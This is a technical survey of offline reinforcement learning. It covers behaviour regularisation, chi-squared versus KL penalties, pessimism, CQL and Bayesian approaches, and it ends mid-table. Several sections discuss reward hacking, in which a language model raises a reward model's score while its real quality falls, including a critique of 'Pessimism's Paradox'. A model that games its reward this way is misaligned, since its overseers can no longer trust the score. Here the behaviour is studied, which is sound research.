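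Implicit Q-learning does poorly in some recent comparisons. In results collected by *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it averages 53 out of 100 over five tasks in which a four-legged robot crosses a large maze, and 4 in a giant one. On four tasks that involve moving two cubes, *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) lists scores of 27, 1, 0 and 0 for implicit Q-learning, compared with 97, 82, 93 and 25 for its own method.

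*Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) added design choices from later work to TD3+BC to produce ReBRAC, which averages 81 in the large maze and 26 in the giant one. Its successor, *ReBRAC-v2* (2026), averages 74.8 across ten OGBench categories, 22.5 points above the next-best method in its comparison. Ten of the 50 tasks were used to choose its settings, so the comparison is not fully independent. Penalising distance from recorded actions is thus still competitive, and the poor scores of implicit Q-learning don't count against behaviour regularisation as a whole.

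Comparisons between offline methods need some caution. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many researchers tuned supposedly offline methods by repeatedly testing them in the real task, often without reporting how much. A hospital with only treatment logs could not tune a method this way. Fujimoto and Gu also found that every offline method they examined, including their own, produced policies whose performance varied widely from one episode to the next, which average scores hide. They suspect that the policies drift into unfamiliar states, which a constraint on actions does not prevent.

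### A budget of departures

A uniform penalty treats every decision alike. If it is strong, the agent can't improve much on the behaviour policy, and if it is weak, small departures accumulate over a long episode. Liu, Chaudhari and Fakoor (2023), in *Budgeting Counterfactual for Offline RL*, instead let the agent depart from the behaviour policy at most *B* times per episode, with no limit on how far it departs each time. The value estimate takes the remaining budget *b* as an extra input. While *b* is above zero, the value of the next state is

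$$V(s',b)=\max\Bigl\{\max_{a'}Q(s',b-1,a'),\ \ \sum_{a'}\beta(a')\,Q(s',b,a')\Bigr\}$$

At each step, the agent either uses one of its *b* remaining departures from the behaviour policy to take the action that looks best, or follows that policy and saves the departure. When *b* reaches zero, it can only follow the policy. If *b* is unlimited, the method becomes ordinary Q-learning. Because the agent plans ahead, it can save its departures for the decisions that matter most, such as the one junction where two recorded routes through a maze could join.

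On 15 D4RL tasks, the better of the method's two versions scored 1142.0 in total, against 1070.4 for implicit Q-learning. On the nine locomotion tasks, two methods that learn a model of the world scored higher. The method did worse when it spent the same budget of departures at random moments, and also when it planned the budget in training but not in use. On the locomotion tasks, it performed about as well as implicit Q-learning with one departure per episode, and beat most earlier methods with ten departures in 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the benchmark, which favours imitation.

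Unlike a KL penalty, a budget allows unsupported actions. It limits how often the agent relies on a doubtful estimate but not how wrong the estimate can be. In the example with ten unsupported actions, a budget of one lets the agent pick the action whose value is overestimated at 0.71, and in a game with a single pull, that budget doesn't restrict the agent.

### Language models and the chi-squared penalty

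Developers of language models use the same mathematics. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximise the reward model's score minus λ times the language model's KL divergence from a *reference model*, usually the version before this stage. The reference model takes the place of the behaviour policy. It gives almost any response at least a tiny probability, so the problem is more often that a response is extremely unlikely than that its probability is zero.

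The penalty often fails to prevent *overoptimisation*, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the quality of the responses falls. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is the wrong measure of distance. Let *w* be the importance weight π/β and *e* the reward model's error on a response. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$E_\pi|e| = E_\beta\bigl[w\,|e|\bigr]\le\sqrt{E_\beta[w^2]}\,\sqrt{E_\beta[e^2]},\qquad E_\beta[w^2]=E_\pi[w]$$

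The last factor in the inequality is the typical error on the reference model's responses, which training keeps small. The error on the new model's responses can be larger by a factor of up to the square root of the average weight. The *chi-squared divergence* is that average weight, apart from a constant and a change of scale, so penalising it limits the error directly. KL averages only the logarithm of the weight. If the new model gives probability 0.1 to a response that had probability one in a million under the reference model, the KL divergence is only about 1, but the average weight is about 10,000 and the error could be 100 times larger. Fujimoto and Gu had seen no fundamental argument for preferring one measure of distance over another, but this inequality is a reason to prefer chi-squared to KL.

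Huang and colleagues build the idea into DPO, a popular method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO relies on the exponential formula derived above, which makes reward equal to λ log *w* plus a constant. Their variant, χPO, replaces log *w* with *w* + log *w*, which is equivalent to penalising both divergences. The KL part keeps every probability above zero, as the derivation requires, and the chi-squared part prevents large increases. With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, a KL penalty can let a response become about 22,000 times more likely, while the combined penalty limits the increase to a factor of roughly 11. The action that rose from 0.001 to 0.13 under KL would reach only 0.0045.

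In one of their examples, the reference model gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses have a probability of 0.005 each. One is worth 1, and the other, like all the remaining responses, is worth 0. About 13% of datasets with 100 comparisons will contain neither rare response, so the learner may mistake the worthless one for the good one. If it does, the KL-penalised model with λ = 0.1 gives the worthless response 60% of the time, and its average value is 0.20. It also gives the safe response less often than the reference model did, even though that response *is* in the data. The combined penalty doesn't correct the mistake either, but it limits the worthless response to 3% and raises the average value to 0.47. Raising λ to 0.2 would bring the KL version up to 0.42, but Huang and colleagues show that in examples of this kind, even with the best λ, the KL version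 improves exponentially more slowly than the combined penalty as data accumulate.

They also trained a language model with a billion parameters to summarise online posts, and had GPT-4o judge the summaries against a baseline:

| λ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

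At the usual setting (top row), the difference is within the margin of error. The benefit appears when the penalty is weak or training goes on too long. This protection is useful because developers can't be sure of the right setting in advance, but the evidence comes from one small model and one task.

### Rare behaviour lost between training stages

All of this assumes that the learner will get no new feedback. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often no longer true. Developers commonly fine-tune a language model on example responses, then train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries responses and receives rewards. The offline stage should therefore produce a policy that is a good starting point for further learning, and this may differ from the policy that performs best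 immediately.

A companion essay, *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience*, explains how good behaviour can disappear during training. Supervised fine-tuning makes responses outside its dataset very unlikely. Reinforcement learning can't reward a response that never occurs, so it mostly changes the balance among responses the model already gives, and a response that fine-tuning nearly eliminated stays lost. Suppose a good but unusual solution has a probability of one in a thousand and fine-tuning cuts it to one in a million. In 10,000 attempts, the original model would almost certainly produce the solution at least once, but the fine-tuned model would have only a 1% chance of doing so.

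The essay cites as evidence findings that reinforcement learning rarely introduces fundamentally new behaviour into language models, and studies of robot control in which conservative training gave stable but slow improvement. *SMAC* (de Lara and Shkurti, 2026) independently reports a result similar to the robot studies. Agents that keep the TD3+BC penalty while learning from new experience avoid an initial drop in performance but end up with worse policies.

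The essay accepts, however, that reinforcement learning can go beyond the starting model's range if it continues for long enough, so the loss depends on the training budget. De Lara and Shkurti also found that conservatism need not prevent later improvement. Their method trains value estimates to rise as actions get closer to recorded ones, especially successful ones, and it continued to improve without a drop on all six tasks they tried. Earlier offline methods often collapsed when online learning began, even after training on datasets large enough to teach an optimal policy, so missing actions can't fully explain the collapse. These were simulated control tasks, so the results don't settle how much language models lose.

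Huang and colleagues want a stronger penalty than KL, while Ni and colleagues want to let the model move further from the fine-tuning data. These positions are compatible because only Ni and colleagues assume that the learner will be able to try rare responses and see the rewards. They would also keep the model close to the broad base model it started from, and relax only the constraint that keeps it close to the narrower fine-tuning dataset.

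They concede that conservatism is appropriate for a policy that is deployed without further learning, and that trying unseen actions may be unacceptable in fields such as healthcare and finance. The unseen arm shows why further learning matters. An agent with one pull left can't use the result to improve a later choice. With a thousand left, trying the second arm a few times would sacrifice little reward and could reveal that it gives a reward every time, which would be worth almost 500 more than staying with the first. A policy that keeps the second arm's probability at zero can't discover this.

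## Pessimism about uncertain actions

When the data only narrow an action's value to a range, an agent can judge the action by the low end of that range, a rule called *pessimism*. The agent scores each action by its estimated value minus a penalty for uncertainty, then takes the action with the highest score. Unlike behaviour regularisation, which penalises actions that the behaviour policy rarely chose, pessimism penalises actions whose value is hard to estimate from the data.

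### The lower confidence bound

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and *n*(*a*) independent trials of action *a* gave an average reward of *q̂*(*a*). By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, there is at least a 95% chance that the true average lies within

$$b(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2\,n(a)}}$$

of *q̂*(*a*). (The 40 is 2/0.05.) The score *q̂*(*a*) − *b*(*a*) is a *lower confidence bound*:

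| Trials | Average reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| 0 | none | none | 0 |

The pessimist takes the first action despite its lower average. For the untried action, the formula divides by zero, and the only safe lower limit is the minimum possible reward. In the unseen-arm problem, the first arm scores 0.48 and the second scores 0, so the pessimist pulls the first. Adding a constant to every reward would not change this choice, because the minimum shifts by the same amount. Importance weighting lacks this property. The agent can use the score of 0 to choose without believing that the second arm never gives a reward.

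Subtracting the penalty matters most when many actions are poorly measured. Suppose one arm has an expected reward of 0.5 and 10,000 trials. A hundred others each have an expected reward of 0.4, return either 1 or 0, and have four trials. There is a 93% chance that at least one of the hundred returned 1 in all four trials. An agent that chooses the arm with the highest average will almost certainly choose one of the worse arms. A pessimistic agent gives even a perfect average over four trials a score of only 0.32, so it chooses the better arm.

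The rule also has a short guarantee. Let *c* be the action the pessimist chooses and *a* any other action. If every true average lies within its interval, then

$$q(a)-q(c)\;\le\; q(a)-\bigl[\hat q(c)-b(c)\bigr]\;\le\; q(a)-\bigl[\hat q(a)-b(a)\bigr]\;\le\; 2\,b(a)$$

The first step holds because *c* is worth at least its score, the second because *c* has the highest score, and the third because the estimate for *a* is at most *b*(*a*) too low. The loss compared with *a* therefore depends only on how precisely we can estimate *a*'s value from the data. For the intervals of all *k* actions to hold at once, we replace 40 with 40*k*. With a thousand actions, of which the best has 1,000 records, the pessimist loses at most 0.15, even if the log has almost no records of the other 999.

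### Pessimistic value iteration

With several steps per episode, uncertainty about later states affects the value of earlier actions. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the rule to this case. For episodes of *H* steps with rewards between 0 and 1, their algorithm works backwards from the end:

1. Set the value of every state after the last step to zero.
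2. At step *h*, use the data to estimate each action's immediate reward plus the value of the state that follows.
3. Subtract a penalty Γ(*s*, *a*) that is, with high probability, at least as large as the error in that estimate.
4. Raise any negative result to zero, and cap the rest at the most the remaining steps could pay.
5. Choose the action with the highest result, record that result as the value of the state, and move to step *h* − 1.

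The penalty depends on the problem. When a table can list every state and action, *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses a penalty proportional to *H*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of records of a given state-action pair. A pair with no records gets the largest penalty, the same as a pair with one record.

In the earlier example, the state *s′* has one well-recorded action worth 0.5 and ten unsupported actions worth 0.4 each. Q-learning valued *s′* at 0.71, so one step earlier it wrongly chose to go there over an alternative worth 0.55. A pessimistic agent scores the ten unsupported actions 0, so if the recorded action has 10,000 records, the agent values *s′* at about 0.49. Going to *s′* is then worth about 0.44 one step earlier, and the agent correctly takes the alternative. Low scores carry back to earlier steps just as inflated ones did, so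 even a well-recorded action scores poorly if it leads to a state where the data cover no actions. This gives the agent a reason to avoid the drift into unfamiliar states that Fujimoto and Gu suspected in other methods.

Jin and colleagues' guarantee follows the same logic as the one for a single choice. The penalties cancel any overestimates, so the learned policy is worth at least its estimated value. For any comparison policy π, the estimate is too low by at most twice the penalties that π would meet along the way. Since the algorithm picks the policy with the highest estimate,

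$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\; V(\pi)-2\sum_{h=1}^{H}E_\pi\bigl[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\bigr]$$

where π̂ is the learned policy. The expectation runs over the states and actions that π meets, so the dataset needs to cover only those. This condition is *single-policy coverage*. Earlier theory usually required data on everything any policy might do, because an overestimate anywhere could mislead the learner. If the data cover the optimal policy well, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K* for *K* recorded episodes. If the optimal policy depends on an unsupported action, the guarantee says little about matching it, but the learner still competes with every policy the data do cover. Jin and colleagues also prove that, for a class of problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no algorithm has a much better worst case.

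In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that when the log comes from a near-expert, the pessimist's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*N* instead of 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of records. Cutting the loss to a tenth then takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times. This faster rate is plausible because copying an expert is enough in any state the expert has visited, so mistakes arise mainly in states missing from the log. With 100 possible states and 10,000 independent records, the chance that the next state is missing from the log is at most about 0.4%, and that limit falls in proportion to 1/*N*.

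### Conservative Q-learning

Counting records doesn't work when a state is a camera image or a set of joint angles that never recurs exactly. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced the best-known practical alternative, CQL, which needs no explicit estimate of uncertainty. Training pushes down the values of actions the current policy favours and pushes up those of recorded actions, while also fitting the usual Q-learning targets.

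In a single state with plenty of data, CQL chooses the values *Q*(*a*) that minimise

$$\lambda\Bigl[\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a)-\sum_a\beta(a)Q(a)\Bigr]+\tfrac12\sum_a\beta(a)\bigl(Q(a)-q(a)\bigr)^2$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to *Q*(*a*) to zero gives

$$Q(a)=q(a)-\lambda\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}-1\right)$$

The fraction is the importance weight. With λ = 0.1, an action's value falls by 0.2 if the policy takes it three times as often as the behaviour policy did, and rises by 0.05 if the policy takes it half as often. Individual values can therefore be too high, but the average over the policy's own choices falls by λ times the chi-squared divergence, the measure of distance that Huang and colleagues recommend for language models. The original paper proves that the full algorithm also underestimates the policy's value under mild conditions, including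 that the policy changes slowly.

If β(*a*) is zero, the squared term for that action disappears, and the formula keeps lowering *Q*(*a*) for as long as the policy gives the action any probability. In practice, the fall is limited because the policy soon stops choosing the action and the network tends to give similar actions similar values.

CQL's penalty only partly reflects uncertainty. If the dataset were a hundred times larger, a true confidence bound would shrink to a tenth of its width, but CQL's penalty would stay the same unless the programmer reduced λ, because the importance weights would not change. CQL is therefore partly a form of behaviour regularisation, and it has the same weakness when the behaviour policy is poor. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), CQL's performance on two simulated robots fell as the share of random behaviour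 in an expert's dataset rose. More recently, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace CQL's one-step updates with updates that use longer stretches of each recorded episode.

### The worst case over models

Pessimism can also apply to whole models of the world instead of single actions. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) takes this approach. The learner keeps every model *M* that is consistent with the data and picks the policy whose worst value across those models is highest:

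$$\max_\pi\ \min_{M\ \text{consistent with the data}} V_M(\pi)$$

This is the *maximin* rule. For a slot machine whose arms are unrelated, it is equivalent to using lower confidence bounds, because the worst consistent model puts every arm at the bottom of its interval. In the unseen-arm problem, that model has a second arm that never pays. (A Bayesian agent would instead average over the models.)

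The two rules differ when the agent knows something that links the actions. Suppose a third and a fourth arm are also untried, but the agent knows that one of them always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but not which. Each has a lower bound of 0, so an agent that scores actions one at a time prefers any arm known to give 0.4. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the linked arms has an expected reward of 0.5 in every consistent model, so maximin over policies ranks the coin toss above the known arm. Similarly, subtracting a separate penalty at every step can combine worst cases that no single model allows together. Pessimistic value iteration is therefore sometimes more cautious than maximin, and CQL only loosely approximates maximin.

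In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) cite one argument for maximin from decision theory. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, including an aversion to uncertainty, must rank its options by their worst expected utility over some set of probability distributions. This argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that an agent should be averse to uncertainty, so Xiao and colleagues look for a justification based on how much reward each rule loses.

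### Is pessimism the best rule?

They study slot machines with at least one trial of every arm, and score each arm by

$$\hat q(a)+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n(a)}}$$

A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives a neutral one that uses the averages without adjustment, and a positive α gives an optimistic one. Xiao and colleagues prove that all three are *minimax optimal* up to a logarithmic factor, provided α is not too large in either direction, even though optimism seems pointless for an agent that can't learn from its next choice. Minimax optimal here means that, for given numbers of trials, no rule has a much smaller worst-case loss.

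A two-arm example shows why. The first arm is worth 0.5 and has 10,000 trials. The second gives a reward of 1 or 0 and has only four trials, so the pessimistic rule subtracts 0.68 from its average and the optimistic rule adds 0.68. The pessimistic rule never chooses the second arm, because its score cannot exceed 0.32, and loses 0.4 if that arm is truly worth 0.9. The optimistic rule always chooses the second arm, because its score is at least 0.68, and loses 0.4 if that arm is truly worth 0.1. The neutral rule loses only about 0.01 on average in either case, since four trials are usually enough to tell 0.9 from 0.1. It is the better rule here, although it did badly with the hundred poorly measured arms.

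Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule comes close to the best achievable result on every individual problem. For any rule, there are problems on which its loss is many times that of another minimax-optimal rule, and this ratio grows without limit as the data increase.

Pessimism therefore needs a further criterion. The one they propose divides the loss on each problem θ by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value:

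$$\sup_\theta\ \frac{\text{loss}(\theta)}{\mathcal E^*(\theta)}$$

Here 𝓔*(θ) is the smallest average error that a good estimator could achieve if the best arm were already known. For the pessimistic rule, this ratio grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of records. For the optimistic and neutral rules, it can grow faster than that by any factor. Pessimism thus does well whenever the data contain a lot of information about the best action, as the 2*b*(*a*) guarantee also implied.

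The criterion is reasonable if the log comes from competent people, who probably tried the best action often. It is hard to defend if the people who produced the log may have overlooked the best action, because it then allows large losses on exactly the problems where pessimism does badly. Xiao and colleagues present the result as a characterisation of pessimism, not as proof that it is the right rule.

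A rough argument from frequency also favours pessimism. Suppose there are ten arms and five of them, picked at random, have plentiful data. Optimism has the better guarantee only if those five are the worst arms, a 1 in 252 chance. With two arms, one of which has plentiful data, each rule is equally likely to have the better guarantee. The argument compares upper limits on the losses, but simulations showed the same pattern in the losses themselves. However, real logs are not random samples of arms, and the argument could favour either rule depending on who chose the actions.

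### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

How people collect data may explain much of pessimism's practical success. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 offline agents. For many agents, they replaced the dataset's true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They then measured how well the agents did at the real task.

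The table gives results for ATAC, an algorithm with a proven pessimistic guarantee, on simulated robots from D4RL. A score of 100 is roughly expert level.

| Dataset | Behaviour policy | True rewards | All zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium quality | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker, medium quality | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, many different policies | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
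| Cheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the first dataset, an agent rewarded for doing the task badly scored more than twice as high as the behaviour policy, and higher than an agent trained on the true rewards. Imitation can't explain this, because a policy trained only to copy the data scored 53.3.

Li and colleagues attribute the result to pessimism combined with the way the data were recorded. A pessimistic agent treats anything outside the data as the worst possible outcome, so it tries to stay within the data for the whole episode, a tendency they call a survival instinct. In the hopper and walker tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls, so long recordings come from robots that stayed upright and kept moving. The researchers also removed the final step of each fall from the datasets with false rewards. Those datasets therefore contained no completed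 falls, and an agent could stay within the data indefinitely only by not falling.

Negating the rewards may not overcome this incentive. If every step gives a reward of −1 and γ = 0.99, continuing forever is worth −100. An agent that values an unknown future at less than −100 will still prefer to stay upright, and ATAC's settings allow values as low as −200.

The failures fit the same explanation. Every cheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps however well the robot runs, so staying within the data doesn't teach the agent to run well. With false rewards, the agent did worse than the behaviour policy. In the hopper dataset collected from many different policies, an agent can stay within the data in many ways, some better than others, and the true rewards made a large difference. More varied data can therefore make a pessimistic agent more dependent on correct rewards.

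Two details weaken the finding somewhat. Li and colleagues used scores on the real task to tune one or two settings of most of the algorithms for each dataset and each kind of false reward. The true reward therefore still had some influence, although they tried at most four combinations each time. Removing the falls also changed some results by itself. On the medium-quality walker data, CQL scored 81.4 with true rewards and 2.0 with zero rewards, but it also scored just 2.1 with true rewards once the falls were removed. Its low score with zero rewards therefore doesn't show that it is especially sensitive to rewards. ATAC barely changed in the same test, from 86.8 to 86.4.

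Because of this effect, a sufficiently pessimistic agent trained on a dataset of only safe states should stay in them without any explicit safety rule. Li and colleagues deleted the unsafe steps from 16 safety datasets and trained ATAC on the rest. It kept within the safety limit on nine tasks, compared with seven for the best specialised method on each task, but on the four tasks that involve circling, it reached about three to six times the limit. The effect can also do harm, since a pessimistic agent may reproduce a social bias in the data even after someone corrects the rewards. It also makes high benchmark scores harder to interpret, because they may result from how the data were collected rather than from the algorithm's ability to maximise reward.

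### Does caution backfire in later training?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a more cautious starting policy increased overoptimisation, also called *reward hacking*. Caution ought to reduce it, because a cautious policy's responses stay close to those the reward model learned from. They used DPO to train a language model with 14 billion parameters on preference data labelled by AI, with the KL penalty λ at 0.31, 1.00 or 2.38. Each version then went through reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, with three smaller models supplying the reward. They measured the damage by adding up, over training, how far the reward models' score rose relative to the model's actual accuracy. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 in order of increasing λ, so the most cautious version appeared to do worst.

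The evidence for this is very weak. Three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The setting that controlled caution in the first stage also controlled the KL penalty in the second, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Sahoo and colleagues propose that caution makes responses less varied and therefore easier to exploit, but variety, measured as entropy, was nearly the same in all three versions (0.81 to 0.82). In their appendix proof, they conclude that variety *increases* with caution, which contradicts the proposition the proof is meant to support.

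The measure of damage has a more serious problem. It divides the reward score and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and counts only positive differences. The difference was negative for most of the training, meaning that accuracy had improved relatively more than the reward score by this definition. For the least cautious version it reached about −3 million, which suggests that the measured accuracy started at zero, so the calculation divided by a tiny constant. If so, any later correct answer would have hidden any reward hacking, and the least cautious version may have scored best for that reason alone.

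The experiment also tests closeness to a reference model rather than a penalty for uncertainty. In the second stage, the language model maximised the average score of the three reward models, whereas a pessimistic method would subtract something where they disagreed. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) proposes training objectives that are pessimistic about the preference model itself, and proves that these objectives resist overoptimisation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu et al., 2026) applies pessimism when a language model writes several responses and a reward model picks the best one. Penalising unfamiliar responses substantially reduced reward hacking. These results support pessimism where the agent relies on a doubtful estimate, but they don't rule out that too much caution at an earlier stage does harm.

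The better-supported drawback of early caution is lost exploration, as with a policy that never pulls the unseen arm. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with rewards that draw the agent towards the boundary of the region the data cover well. There, the agent can gather new information while a simulator is still reliable enough to keep it safe.

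## Averaging over the models the data allow

A pessimist scores the unseen arm at 0, the worst payout the data allow. A Bayesian learner treats an untried action as uncertain, which is not the same as bad. It starts from a *prior*, which gives a probability to each possible model of the world, and uses the dataset to turn the prior into a *posterior*. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, averaged over the posterior:

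$$\max_\pi \sum_M P(M\mid D)\,V_M(\pi),\qquad P(M\mid D)\propto P(M)\,P(D\mid M)$$

Here *D* is the dataset, and V_M(π) is the total reward that policy π would earn if model *M* were true.

### What one trial is worth

Suppose the seen arm gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull. The unseen arm's reward is also constant, and is either 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. For a single pull, both arms have an expected reward of 0.5.

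With 100 pulls, the agent can try the unseen arm once and then keep the better arm. If the unseen arm pays 0.9, the agent earns 90. If it pays 0.1, the agent earns 0.1 + 99 × 0.5 = 49.6. The average is 69.8, against 50 for never trying it. The trial itself costs nothing on average, so the whole difference of 19.8 is the *value of information*: what the agent gains because it can act on the result. (A maximin agent would refuse the trial, because its worst case is 49.6 instead of 50.)

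The two possibilities don't need to be equally likely. Let *q* be the probability that the unseen arm pays 0.9, and let *n* be the number of pulls. Trying the arm gains 0.4*n* if it is good and loses 0.4 if it is bad, so the trial is worthwhile when

$$0.4\,n\,q>0.4\,(1-q)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q>\frac{1}{n+1}$$

With 100 pulls, a 1% chance that the arm is good is enough.

If the arms pay 1 or 0 at random, one pull reveals less. Suppose the seen arm pays half the time, and the agent regards every payout rate for the unseen arm as equally likely. One reasonable plan is to pull the unseen arm nine times and keep it only if it pays at least five times. This plan earns 60.3 on average over 100 pulls, while an agent that knew the payout rate in advance would average 62.5. The plan earns about 3.6 less than never trying the unseen arm if that arm's true rate is 0.1, and about 40 more if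 it is 0.9.

### Ignorance as a hidden state

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. An agent that knows the MDP can act optimally from the current state alone. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) shows that the current state is no longer enough when the dataset leaves the agent uncertain about the MDP.

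They treat the unknown model as a hidden part of the state. At the start of each episode, chance draws a model from the posterior. The model stays fixed until the episode ends, and the agent never observes it directly. Maximising the Bayesian objective is the same as acting optimally in this imaginary problem, which they call an *epistemic POMDP*. (A POMDP is a partially observable MDP, and "epistemic" means that the hidden part is something the agent doesn't know about a world that is in fact fixed.)

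As the agent acts, it updates its belief about the model from its history *h*, the record of what has happened so far in the episode:

$$P(M\mid D,h)\propto P(M\mid D)\,P(h\mid M)$$

Ghosh and colleagues prove that an optimal policy needs only the current state and this belief. Because the belief changes during the episode, the agent may act differently when it returns to the same state. The slot machine has only one state, so a policy without memory must pull the unseen arm with the same probability every time. In the first example above, every such policy earns 50 on average.

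Another example is a room with four doors, only one of them unlocked. A picture shows which one, but the agent has seen too few pictures to read every new one correctly. Suppose it reads 70% of them correctly. A deterministic policy without memory escapes 70% of the time and otherwise pushes at the same locked door for the whole episode, because a failed attempt leaves the state unchanged. Pessimism doesn't help, since it only changes which door the agent gets stuck at. An agent that remembers which doors it has tried can move on to the others, so it needs at most four attempts.

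Their algorithm, APE-V, trains a set of value functions and gives them equal weight at the start of an episode. After each step, it lowers the weight of those whose predictions fitted that step badly, and the policy takes the current weights as an input. In the locked-door task, the policy often escaped even when only one of the value functions classified the picture correctly. On new mazes, APE-V succeeded 31% of the time after training on 200 mazes, compared with 23% for a pessimistic version. After training on 1,000 mazes, the rates were 79% and 75%, a difference about the size of the error margin. Gains on the D4RL robot tasks were also small, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to datasets that rarely leave several clearly different hypotheses open.

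They also describe a driver whose data come mostly from main roads, with a few trips along side streets that might be faster. The adaptive driver tries a side street and turns back if it is blocked. If the data included no side-street trips, they would expect the adaptive driver to do no better than one who stays on the main roads. The Bayesian objective doesn't imply this, since a prior could still make a side street worth trying. But APE-V has no explicit prior over roads, and it trains each value function with a pessimistic method.

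### A Bayesian learner without the pessimism

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) drop the pessimism. They call their method NEUBAY, for "neutral Bayesian", and first test it on the unseen-arm problem, with 100 pulls per game.

They trained an *ensemble*, a set of separate neural networks that each predict the arms' rewards, and treated the networks as equally likely models. The predictions clustered around 0.5 for the seen arm, but there was about ten times as much disagreement for the unseen one. They then trained a policy with memory on simulated games, each governed by one of these networks. For comparison, they trained pessimistic agents by subtracting a multiple of the disagreement from the predicted rewards.

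With a large enough penalty, the pessimistic agent pulled the seen arm every time, whatever the unseen arm paid. The Bayesian agent tried the unseen arm briefly and then settled on the better arm. The Bayesian agent earned slightly less than the pessimistic one when the unseen arm's true payout rate was below 0.5, and clearly more when the rate was above that.

Ni and colleagues also prove that a Bayesian policy can beat a pessimistic one by a definite margin. They prove this by constructing one favourable case, in which the neglected arm is the better one. The behaviour policy in that case pulls the arm rarely, because a probability of zero would make a quantity in the bound infinite, so the theorem doesn't quite cover the experiment that motivates it, where the arm is never pulled.

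### Why simulate hundreds of steps?

Without a penalty for unfamiliar actions, the overestimation that troubles Q-learning returns. NEUBAY's main defence is to simulate much further ahead than usual. From a recorded situation, it picks one network from the ensemble and simulates *H* steps of the current policy, a procedure called a *rollout*. It keeps the same network throughout, since early observations would tell the agent little about later ones if the model changed at every step. The target for the first action's value is then

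$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{j+1}+\gamma^H Q(h_H,a_H)$$

where the r̂ terms are simulated rewards and *Q* is the learned estimate of everything after the last simulated step. The worst overestimates usually come from *Q*, and the target multiplies that error by γ^H. With γ = 0.99, 95% of the error remains after five steps, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500.

The price is that mistakes in the simulated states accumulate. NEUBAY limits them in two ways:

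- **Layer normalisation** rescales the signals inside each network, which caps how far the predicted state can move in one step. The total drift then grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. In one test without it, the predicted states blew up after about ten steps.
- **Truncation** ends a rollout when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. The learner then uses *Q* for the remaining value instead of assuming the worst, so *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience* argues that truncation is not a form of pessimism.

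However, if the networks' predictions differ more for an unsupported action than for anything in the recorded data, truncation ends the rollout immediately after that action. The action's estimated value is then one simulated reward plus almost the full weight of *Q*, which is itself an extrapolation. Long rollouts therefore help least with the most unfamiliar actions. The slot-machine experiment avoided this problem by simulating every game to the end.

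### Results on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on simulated robots that run, handle objects or cross mazes. The table compares its average score in each group with the best rival's. All four rivals are pessimistic, and in the last two rows the best rival is chosen only from methods that learn a model of the world.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
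| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robotic hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
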